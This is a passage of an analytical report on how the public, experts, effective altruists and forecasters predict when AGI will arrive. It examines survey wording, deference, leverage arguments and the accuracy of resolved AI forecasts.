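Anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' AGI date should mention the assumption behind it. Someone with the median expert's views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, which is half of 80%, and would not think it more likely than not until the late 2050s. The definition also pushes the date later, because a system that could do all the work but cost ten times as much as people would not count. In a footnote to the same announcement, the institute also defined AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority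 of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of skill but does not require success in every occupation.

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, designed to represent US adults, the median respondent expected AGI in two years (2025) and human-level AI, sentient AI and superintelligence in five (2028). These dates are much earlier than the LEAP experts' dates, and they seem inconsistent with the LEAP public's forecast of 2037 for a single programming milestone.

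The most likely reason is that people were answering different questions. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* acknowledges that the survey did not define any of these terms. Respondents seem to have used "AGI" loosely, since their median estimate put it three years before human-level AI. That order is impossible under LEAP's definition, because a system that outperforms most professionals in every office job is already at human level. Many respondents may have taken "general intelligence" to mean a program that can talk about almost anything, which ChatGPT could arguably do by 2023. The median estimate was also five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Respondents may have expected one to follow quickly from the other, or they may have used "five years" to mean "soon".

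*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the 2021 and 2023 rounds of AIMS, reports medians that leave out everyone who thought the technology would never exist. Suppose that 30 people in 100 say never, and the other 70 give dates with a median of five years. Only 35 of the 100 then expect AGI within five years, so the median for the whole group is later than that, perhaps much later. LEAP's 2050 also leaves out the possibility that AGI never arrives, so both surveys make AGI look closer than their respondents as a whole believe. Leaving out "never" can explain part of the gap between the surveys only if it removed a much larger share of opinion from AIMS than the 20% that LEAP's median expert assigned to "never".

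People who think AGI already exists cause the opposite problem, because dropping their answers gives a later median than counting them as zero years. There may have been many such people in 2023, when a fifth of AIMS respondents thought some AI was already sentient.

The samples and dates differ as well. AIMS surveyed a broad sample of adults soon after ChatGPT appeared. LEAP's public members had volunteered for long forecasting exercises, were competing for accuracy prizes and had seen two or three more years of AI news. They also read current figures before answering, which can lower forecasts of AI progress. A person who has just read that AI can reliably complete 1.5-hour tasks may be less likely to predict that it will soon do everything.

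Surveys from before ChatGPT also found that the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey report by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The median expert in that study gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly meaning human-level AI, by 2061, while the median non-expert gave the same chance by 2039. In GovAI's own survey, respondents with computer science or engineering degrees also gave somewhat later dates than other respondents. GovAI raised, but did not endorse, the possibility that differences in the definitions given to respondents could explain such gaps.

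The AIMS medians are therefore weak evidence that Americans expect what LEAP calls AGI within a few years. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can judge whether the two-year forecast is right or wrong. The LEAP announcement compared experts with superforecasters on AGI but gave no median for the public. To find out how much of the gap comes from the wording, a survey would have to give LEAP's definition to half of a representative sample and only the word "AGI" to the other half.

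### How a predicted vote became a probability

Many panelists may have misread the question behind one LEAP result, in which the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts did. In the first survey, panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Freelance software work that AI can do | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | About half of jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student |
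| Moderate | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | Drafts novels that publishers would accept with normal editing |
| Rapid | All of it, at least as well as any human freelancer | Writes a prize-winning novel, and shortens years of research to months or less |

The survey asked experts and the public what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, and the public's figure for the rapid scenario was 26%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the experts' answers as the chance they gave each scenario.

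Critics in the EA community pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote may go with a 90% chance that the candidate wins. For the LEAP question, let p be a panelist's probability that rapid progress will be the right description, a the share of the panel that would then choose "rapid", and b the share that would choose it if it were wrong. The share of votes the panelist should expect is

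expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 10% would mistakenly choose it if it didn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A panelist who misread the question and gave a probability would answer 20%. One who gave the most likely result of the vote would answer 10%, because slower progress is more likely and "rapid" would then get 10% of the votes. All three answers express the same belief about AI. The expected share is certain to equal the probability only if the panelist thinks the future panel will be unanimous and correct.

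By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. The new wording matches what the survey asked, but the institute couldn't correct the answers, and nobody knows how many panelists understood the question that way. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. If someone with that much practice could misread it, many members of the public probably did too.

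Critics also objected to the scenarios. One argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left panelists who expected less with nothing to choose. An author of the LEAP report replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered any future with less progress than it described. He added that some people had instead complained that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. Choosing the best match does give panelists who expected less an option, but the label "slow" may still have suggested to panelists that they should expect at least that much progress.

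The institute defended the voting question by arguing that it could score a predicted vote in 2030, whereas people might never agree on which scenario had come true. It would have kept this advantage if it had asked panelists for their own probabilities and, separately, for their predictions of the vote. The institute also noted that this was one question among many, and that several others supported its main findings. For example, the public's forecasts of slower change in work hours and driverless taxis do not depend on the scenarios.

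The three-point difference between the public and the experts is very hard to interpret. Besides the confusion over votes, people with no firm view may have split their answer about evenly among the three scenarios. Enough such answers would raise the public's average for "rapid" above the experts' even if the public did not expect faster progress than the experts did.

Much smaller changes in format can move answers further. In a 2023 survey on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some respondents for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for a "1 in X" chance, showing them examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, and their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

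### Why people who expect slower progress call it too fast

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, which may seem to contradict LEAP's finding that the public expects less progress than experts do. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports nearly the same overall figure, 63%, for February 2026. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

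People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its speed with the speed they would like, so their answer, like worry, is not a forecast. Someone who expects AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2037 may be alarmed by the prospect, while a researcher who expects it in 2030 looks forward to it.

LEAP's results suggest that the public expects less benefit from AI than experts and superforecasters do, and so has less reason to welcome even slow progress. In the eighth survey, 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Only 37% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 58% of experts.

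People who say AI is developing too fast may also be thinking more about the rules around AI than about its abilities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told them he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Someone with that worry may think AI is developing too fast because job protections aren't keeping up, regardless of when they expect AGI.

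A public that expects AGI very soon can also think development is too fast. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median forecast for AGI was two years, and 49% of respondents thought development was too fast, according to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. The wording and samples differ too much between 2023 and 2026 to show a trend, but a large share of respondents chose "too fast" both times.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. By their own recollection, then, they had underestimated it. But surprise at recent progress does not necessarily lead people to expect more in the future. LEAP's public panel raised its forecast of AI's impact by only 0.07 of a level between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

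## What effective altruists and AI safety advocates believe, and the errors they are accused of

Nobody keeps a register of effective altruists or AI safety advocates, so pollsters cannot weight a sample of them the way they weight a sample of Americans to match the census. Surveys reach whoever attends an event, reads a forum or follows a link. The most detailed figures on timelines come from leaders, whose views may differ from those of ordinary members.

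### The summit survey of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly.

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
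| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

An optional question asked for the year by which AGI had a 25% chance, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030.

In this survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people do them. The machines had to be possible to build, but employers did not have to be using them. This definition includes the work of barbers and builders, which most definitions of AGI leave out. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer-based jobs.

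The 25% risk figure is easy to misquote as the chance AI safety leaders give to AI killing everyone. The question did not mention AI, so an answer could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, though people at this summit presumably had AI mainly in mind. It also combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. In a small poll on the EA Forum, about 80% of 21 voters did not count disempowerment as "doom".

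The leaders also disagreed widely about risk. Nine put it at 70% or more, while a quarter put it at 14% or less. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### Who becomes an AI safety leader

One reader of the results objected that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to find AI safety urgent, and so seldom become leaders in the field. People who worry about AI's present harms but doubt that AGI is near often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

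Even a modest effect of this kind could produce most of the apparent agreement. In the survey, 73% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035. Suppose people who once considered a career in AI safety had been evenly split on whether AGI was that likely. If those who thought so were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to attend the summit, 73% of attendees would hold that view.

The objection means the survey isn't independent evidence that AGI is near, but the objection isn't evidence that the 73% are wrong. Seismologists who think a fault is dangerous are more likely to spend their careers studying it, but their warnings may still be correct.

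Another reader complained that the guests came largely from one social circle, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk, and that some had read memos by its central figures before answering the survey. The organisers agreed that this had some effect but thought it was smaller than he suggested, partly because many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos. A broader guest list might have moved the numbers either way, because it would have included more academic machine learning researchers, who are less worried on average, but also more people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leading figures are much more pessimistic than the summit's median.

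### Ordinary members and campaigners

No representative survey of effective altruists' AI timelines seems to exist. The closest large source is the EA Survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which received about 1,850 responses on priorities in 2024. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that about 70% of respondents considered AI risks a top or near-top priority, roughly the same share as for global health and poverty.

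Respondents generally said they were comfortable supporting work with a small chance of a large impact, and those who gave AI a higher priority were also more likely to think that effects on the very long-term future matter most. Someone with these values could put AI first while thinking AGI very unlikely within ten years, so the 70% figure does not mean that 70% think AGI is close.

In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, an informal vote on the EA Forum in late 2025, the median voter expected AI to be able to do the intellectual tasks of human experts by 2035, and about 15% expected it by 2030. The summit's leaders gave an earlier median, 2033, even though their definition included physical jobs. The poll's organiser suspected that EAs who work on AI were more likely to vote, in which case the typical EA expects AGI later than 2035.

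EAs may also misjudge what other EAs think. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. About 30% approved and about 35% disapproved of the movement's shift towards "longtermist" causes, which aim to benefit the distant future and include much of its AI work. The participants had predicted much more support. Rethink Priorities disputed the conclusion that engaged EAs are lukewarm about these causes, because in its own larger samples the staff of EA organisations gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. The participants were still systematically wrong about their own sample, which suggests that the movement's reputation may be a poor guide to what EAs believe.

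Even less is known about campaign groups. PauseAI wants an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, and ControlAI lobbies politicians to prevent superintelligence. No published survey appears to cover the timelines or risk estimates of either group's supporters. Leaders' speeches and leaflets are poor evidence of what a typical volunteer believes, so any claim that AI safety campaigners in general expect AGI too soon is a guess.

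### Ten years as the default

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, complained that people in the field often treat timelines of one to ten years as a "default position" that others have to argue against. He gave the full automation of remote work a 30% chance within ten years, and his median estimate was about 20 years.

The complaint fits the summit's leaders fairly well, but it would not have fitted the movement a few years earlier. As late as 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder of EA, wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that AGI might be more than 50 years away, but might also come within 20.

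Erdil first asks which trend leads to AGI within a few years. No benchmark measures how close AI is to replacing remote workers, so he uses the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a rough measure of AI's economic importance. Americans in jobs that can be done from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year. He scales this up to the world, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs elsewhere, and estimates that remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years.

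Erdil thinks 250 years is far too pessimistic and expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the next doubling takes one year. At a constant growth rate, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, each one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and all seven take 26 years. Internet companies went through a similar slowdown. Their revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

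People with shorter timelines usually expect AI to speed up its own development. They argue that once AI can do AI research, better software will produce more and better AI researchers, who will improve the software again. Erdil replies that researchers also need computing power for experiments and data from the real world, and that a shortage of either would stop the process. He admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in AI software will become ten times faster for several months without much growth in computing power.

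He also expects AI workers to need a lot of hardware. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents had recently begun to do. If that advantage keeps shrinking as tasks get harder, replacing all remote workers may take about as much computing power as their brains provide. On Erdil's figures, the world's Nvidia data centre chips had less than a thousandth of the computing power of all human brains in late 2024. Twenty more years of falling prices, and spending of $10 trillion a year, would give data centres about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

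The use of revenue to measure progress towards AGI is the weakest part of the case. One reader pointed out that Nvidia's sales measure what companies put into AI, not the work they get out of it, so overinvestment would make AGI look closer than it is. Revenue can also make AGI look further away than it is. If competition made AI labour very cheap, AI could take over all remote work while earning far less than $20 trillion.

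No outcome in 2035 could by itself refute either Erdil's 30% or the leaders' roughly 50%. Erdil does show that short timelines need an argument, a fair criticism of anyone who treats them as the default. The two camps have also moved closer together. According to Toby Ord's comparison, Erdil now expects remote work to be automated sooner than he did in 2023, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects it later than he did then.

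### Deferring to a few forecasters

Yarrow Bouchard, whose posts accuse EA of wrongly treating AGI as imminent, thinks many members take their timelines on trust. In Bouchard's view, these members believe that a community so proud of its reasoning would have noticed any obvious flaw in the argument, so they discount critics who claim to have found one.

If that is true, a survey of many EAs contains far fewer independent judgements than it has respondents. Statisticians can estimate the number with

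effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of forecasters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With 59 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 59 / 18.4, or about three. Averaging the whole group's answers would then be only as reliable as averaging those of three people who had worked separately. Nobody has measured this correlation among EAs, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

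Examples of deference are easy to find but hard to generalise from. A reviewer challenged a career guide by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to EAs, for stating that many experts "now" thought existing machine learning methods could lead to transformative AI, and asked for evidence that the number was rising. The writer had only imperfect surveys but kept the sentence, trusting someone senior at Anthropic and other contacts to know the field. The writer later responded to criticism by saying that the claim was a weak one and also drew on conversations with many other people in AI.

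Some forecasters try to prevent such chains of deference. One AI safety researcher wrote that he usually states probabilities close to his own unadjusted view, so that people who defer to him are not indirectly deferring to others. He added that accounting for other people's opinions makes his range wider and his median later. So deference does not always shorten timelines, and an EA who deferred to a broad range of experts would probably expect AGI later than one who followed the summit's leaders. The leaders' own medians also range from 2027 to 2045, too wide a spread for simple copying to explain.

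### Reducing a range to a date

Ord shows how much a single year leaves out by dividing Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top human experts into US presidential terms. The chance is 28% during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

The summit survey shows how averages can encourage this mistake. Half of the leaders gave a median between 2031 and 2036. That range measures how much their medians differ, though a reader might take it as their range of uncertainty. If all 59 people had answered "2033, but it could be 2028 or 2100", the range of medians would have been zero. The survey asked for the years by which they saw a 25% and a 50% chance of arrival, but not a 75% or 90% chance, so it doesn't show how much probability they give to a late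 arrival. Individual forecasts can be extremely wide. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

Bouchard objects that wide ranges let forecasters avoid being proven wrong. Someone who gave AGI a 60% chance by 2033 can still defend that number in 2034 if AGI hasn't arrived. Bouchard also accuses EAs of "kicking the can down the road" by repeatedly postponing their predicted dates.

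A predicted date for AGI that moves back is weaker evidence of error than it seems. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. Until AGI arrives, their median date is always about six and a half years away, so after three years it has moved back by three years, although they have not changed their mind about anything. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more that should count against the forecaster, who gave ten years without AGI a 35% chance and 22 years a 10% chance.

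Forecasters who only postpone their predicted dates deserve more suspicion than those who revise in both directions. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported in 2026 that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4.

### Whether short timelines give work more leverage

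Many effective altruists and safety researchers concentrate on the possibility that AGI comes soon, even if they think it will probably come later. They argue that their work would do more good in that case, because fewer people would be working on the problem and the danger would be greater with less time to prepare.

*Timelines to what* puts rough numbers on this idea. It gives worlds where AI arrives before 2029 three times the importance of worlds where it arrives in 2029–2036, and gives later worlds a third of that middle period's importance. If someone assigns the three periods probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the earliest gets 53% of their attention after weighting and the latest gets 12%. An observer who saw that person spend half their time on AGI before 2029 might conclude that they expected it by then, even though they gave it only a 20% chance. Some of the supposed overconfidence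 in EA could be this kind of misunderstanding.

*Timelines to what* says that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". It describes them as crudely adapted from the median answers a funder's staff gave to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the case for short timelines leaves out half of the calculation. It distinguishes two ways of doing good:

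benefit from preventing an AI takeover = reduction in the risk × value of the future without a takeover

benefit from improving the future = increase in its value × chance of avoiding a takeover

The usual argument is based only on how far people can reduce the risk, but other factors, such as the value of a future without a takeover, also depend on when AI arrives. Forethought compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At the top of that range, short timelines offer more leverage only if someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case could cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

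Later arrival also gives the field time to grow. Forethought estimates that the EA community has grown 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. It concludes that experienced researchers and funders who want to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years, researchers toward the early end of that range and funders toward the late end. It adds that people who want to improve the future in other ways should probably focus on timelines longer than ten years.

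These conclusions depend on values and political guesses as well as forecasts. Forethought rates the 2045 world below the 2035 one largely because it expects authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. One reader asked why we should expect America to lose its lead. A defender of the usual argument might reply that work aimed at early AGI will often still be useful if AGI comes late, whereas slow projects are worthless if it comes early. Ord thinks people can take this worry too far. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value.

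The general claim that short timelines always give more leverage is therefore unsound, though it may be right for particular people. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note. Nobody has surveyed how many EAs believe the general claim, but timelines seem to affect how leaders would allocate resources. At the summit, respondents whose median timeline was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later medians leaned clearly towards spending less.

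### Outside experts

Bouchard's broadest accusation is that EAs accept weak arguments for imminent AGI from one another while dismissing experts who disagree. The EA Survey offers some support. Pedersen and Moss found that respondents leaned slightly against deferring to mainstream experts on most topics, and that those who gave AI higher priority leaned further against it. But people can reject deference as a rule and still know what the experts think. To test whether EAs ignore experts, researchers could ask EAs to estimate the results of expert surveys and compare their answers with the actual figures.

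EAs also have a reason not to follow those surveys blindly. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI* uses ESPAI to argue that experts expect AGI much later than EAs do, in 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. One reader thought the 69-year gap between two similar questions suggested that many of the researchers had not thought carefully about either. Critics of EA forecasts make a similar argument. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that the wording of a question can enormously bias the answers to an expert survey. If so, critics who cite expert surveys against EA have to discount them too.

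The sceptics also make questionable claims. *Even after GPT-4* states that self-driving cars remain at roughly the same level of deployment as five or even ten years ago. Driverless taxis were still rare at the end of 2024, but ten years earlier no driverless taxi service was open to the public.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* gives a specific date for its prediction. It cites language models' poor results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people, and mistakes such as stating that an event in 2025 could have caused one in 2024. Someone replied to similar arguments by pointing out that the best score on the harder version of ARC-AGI had risen from under 10% to 29% during 2025. If scores are rising that fast, current failures are poor evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

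Some sceptics are also far more confident than the EAs they criticise. One commenter on the EA Forum poll put the chance of AGI by 2035 at much less than 0.01%, for reasons that included a conviction that larger versions of today's networks will never be generally intelligent. The commenter also argued that nobody can predict scientific discoveries, but that unpredictability cannot justify near-certainty about the next ten years. They suggested that a random number between 1 and 275 might be as good a guide to the date as any forecast. If the number of years until AGI were drawn at random from that range, the chance of AGI by 2035 would be 10 in 275, or 3.6%, which is more than 300 times higher than the commenter's figure.

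### What the 76% in the AAAI survey means

Bouchard and other sceptics often cite the finding that 76% of AI experts think scaling is unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. It comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, 67% of them from people based mainly in universities and about 20% from students. The 76% is a share of only those who answered the question about whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

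Readers soon took the result to mean more than it did. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* calls the industry's spending a "dead end" in its headline, but AI systems that never become AGI could still be worth a great deal of money. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* has a milder headline, but it mentions only language models, while the question covered every current approach. Other readers go further and treat the 76% as the share of experts who think AGI is far away or impossible.

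The question asked about a method, and it gave no deadline. A researcher can think that existing methods will fail and that someone will soon find a better one. The chance of AGI by a given year is

P(AGI) = s + (1 − s) × m

where s is the chance that scaling current approaches produces it by then, and m is the chance that something new does so if scaling does not. Two imaginary researchers who both chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" might have these views about 2040:

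| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling current approaches produces AGI (s) | 15% | 5% |
| If not, something new does (m) | 50% | 5% |
| AGI by 2040 | 57.5% | 9.75% |

A and B both belong to the 76%, but A thinks AGI by 2040 is more likely than not, while B thinks it is very unlikely. The survey cannot show how many respondents resemble either of them.

Other parts of the AAAI report suggest that many respondents doubted the method more than the goal. Among those who answered questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Today's language models work mainly by other means, so people with this view would naturally doubt that scaling them up is enough. The report's chapter on robotics says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building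 machines that match or exceed human performance.

A different group of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. That is 17 years later than the summit's 2033.

The AAAI survey's 76% also comes from only part of its sample, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Reasoning was chosen by 55%, and robotics and other physical AI by 31%. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 people. They may have had stronger opinions about AGI, in either direction, than those who skipped the topic.

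van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, draws attention to another result, that 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and only 23% to pursuing AGI directly. This is a preference about what researchers should do. It would be a mistake to add it to the 76% as further evidence that AGI is distant, since a person might want caution precisely because they think AGI is close.

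The 76% figure is evidence against the claim that experts generally expect more chips and data to be enough. It counts against EA leaders only if they expect that too, and the summit survey had no question about this. The phrase "current approaches" will also become harder to apply as systems change. If a company builds AGI by giving a language model a new kind of memory, the two sides will disagree about whether to call it scaling or a breakthrough.

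## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys whose questions have resolved

Researchers have collected thousands of forecasts of what AI would do by dates that have now passed. Unlike forecasts of AGI in 2033 or 2050, these can already be scored, and most of those about technical progress underestimated it.

The pattern goes back at least to 2021. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, describes a contest that year in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had superforecasters on the forecasting site Hypermind predict the best AI scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. The benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The superforecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022, and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.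 It reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the record reached 68%.

Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower still, although he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He did much better the next year. The July 2023 MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

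The XPT was a broader test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and domain experts make forecasts and try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
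| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Because a benchmark score can take many values, well-calibrated forecasters will on average give about a 50% chance to a score at least as high as the one that occurs, so these averages should be well below 100%. If the figures in the table are probabilities of that kind, and the four results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average as low as the experts' 24.6% about one time in 25, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about one time in 1,000. But all four results depended on better language models. If they were perfectly correlated, they would count as one result, and the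 chances would be about one in four and one in ten. The experts may therefore have been unlucky, but the superforecasters probably expected too little progress.

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. For the yes-or-no question of whether AI would reach gold level by July 2025, the Brier scores are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

A forecast of 50% would have received a Brier score of 0.25, and a forecast of 0% would have received 1. The two groups' scores are similar because the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities, even though the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

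The participants did not underestimate new technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times the actual amount in 2024.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. The no-change rule would have been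 useless for the AI questions, since it could not have predicted a gold medal. It did well overall because many of the other questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, even for people who forecast regularly. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across all questions but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. These particular AI questions may just have been harder than the rest.

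The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks, though it had hoped accuracy would show whose views on existential risk deserve more trust. The Olympiad miss is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the superforecasters' views on extinction. Because the accuracy scores also included questions on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, a score based only on AI might track views on AI risk better, but four related results are too few to rank individuals reliably.

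More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that one would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader who checked the tournament's report, the experts' cost forecasts began much higher than the superforecasters' and came down after discussion, so persuasion seems to have moved the better-informed group in the wrong direction.

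### Twenty-first-century milestones, according to AI researchers

ESPAI, the survey of published AI researchers, has a longer record. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, and 15% took part. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation avoided mentioning risk so that worried researchers would not be more likely to respond than others. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction has been at least 5% in each published round, and in 2023 it was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject.

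The survey uses two definitions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the year in which the combined forecast for each reaches a 50% probability.

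| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared. These forecasts have not resolved, and the headline years depend on how the question is asked. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers. Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance gave a median of 20. Among those asked for the probability within a stated number of years, the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Adamczewski combined the answers on HLMI and full automation and put the median expert's probability at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of the researchers gave less than 1% by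 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

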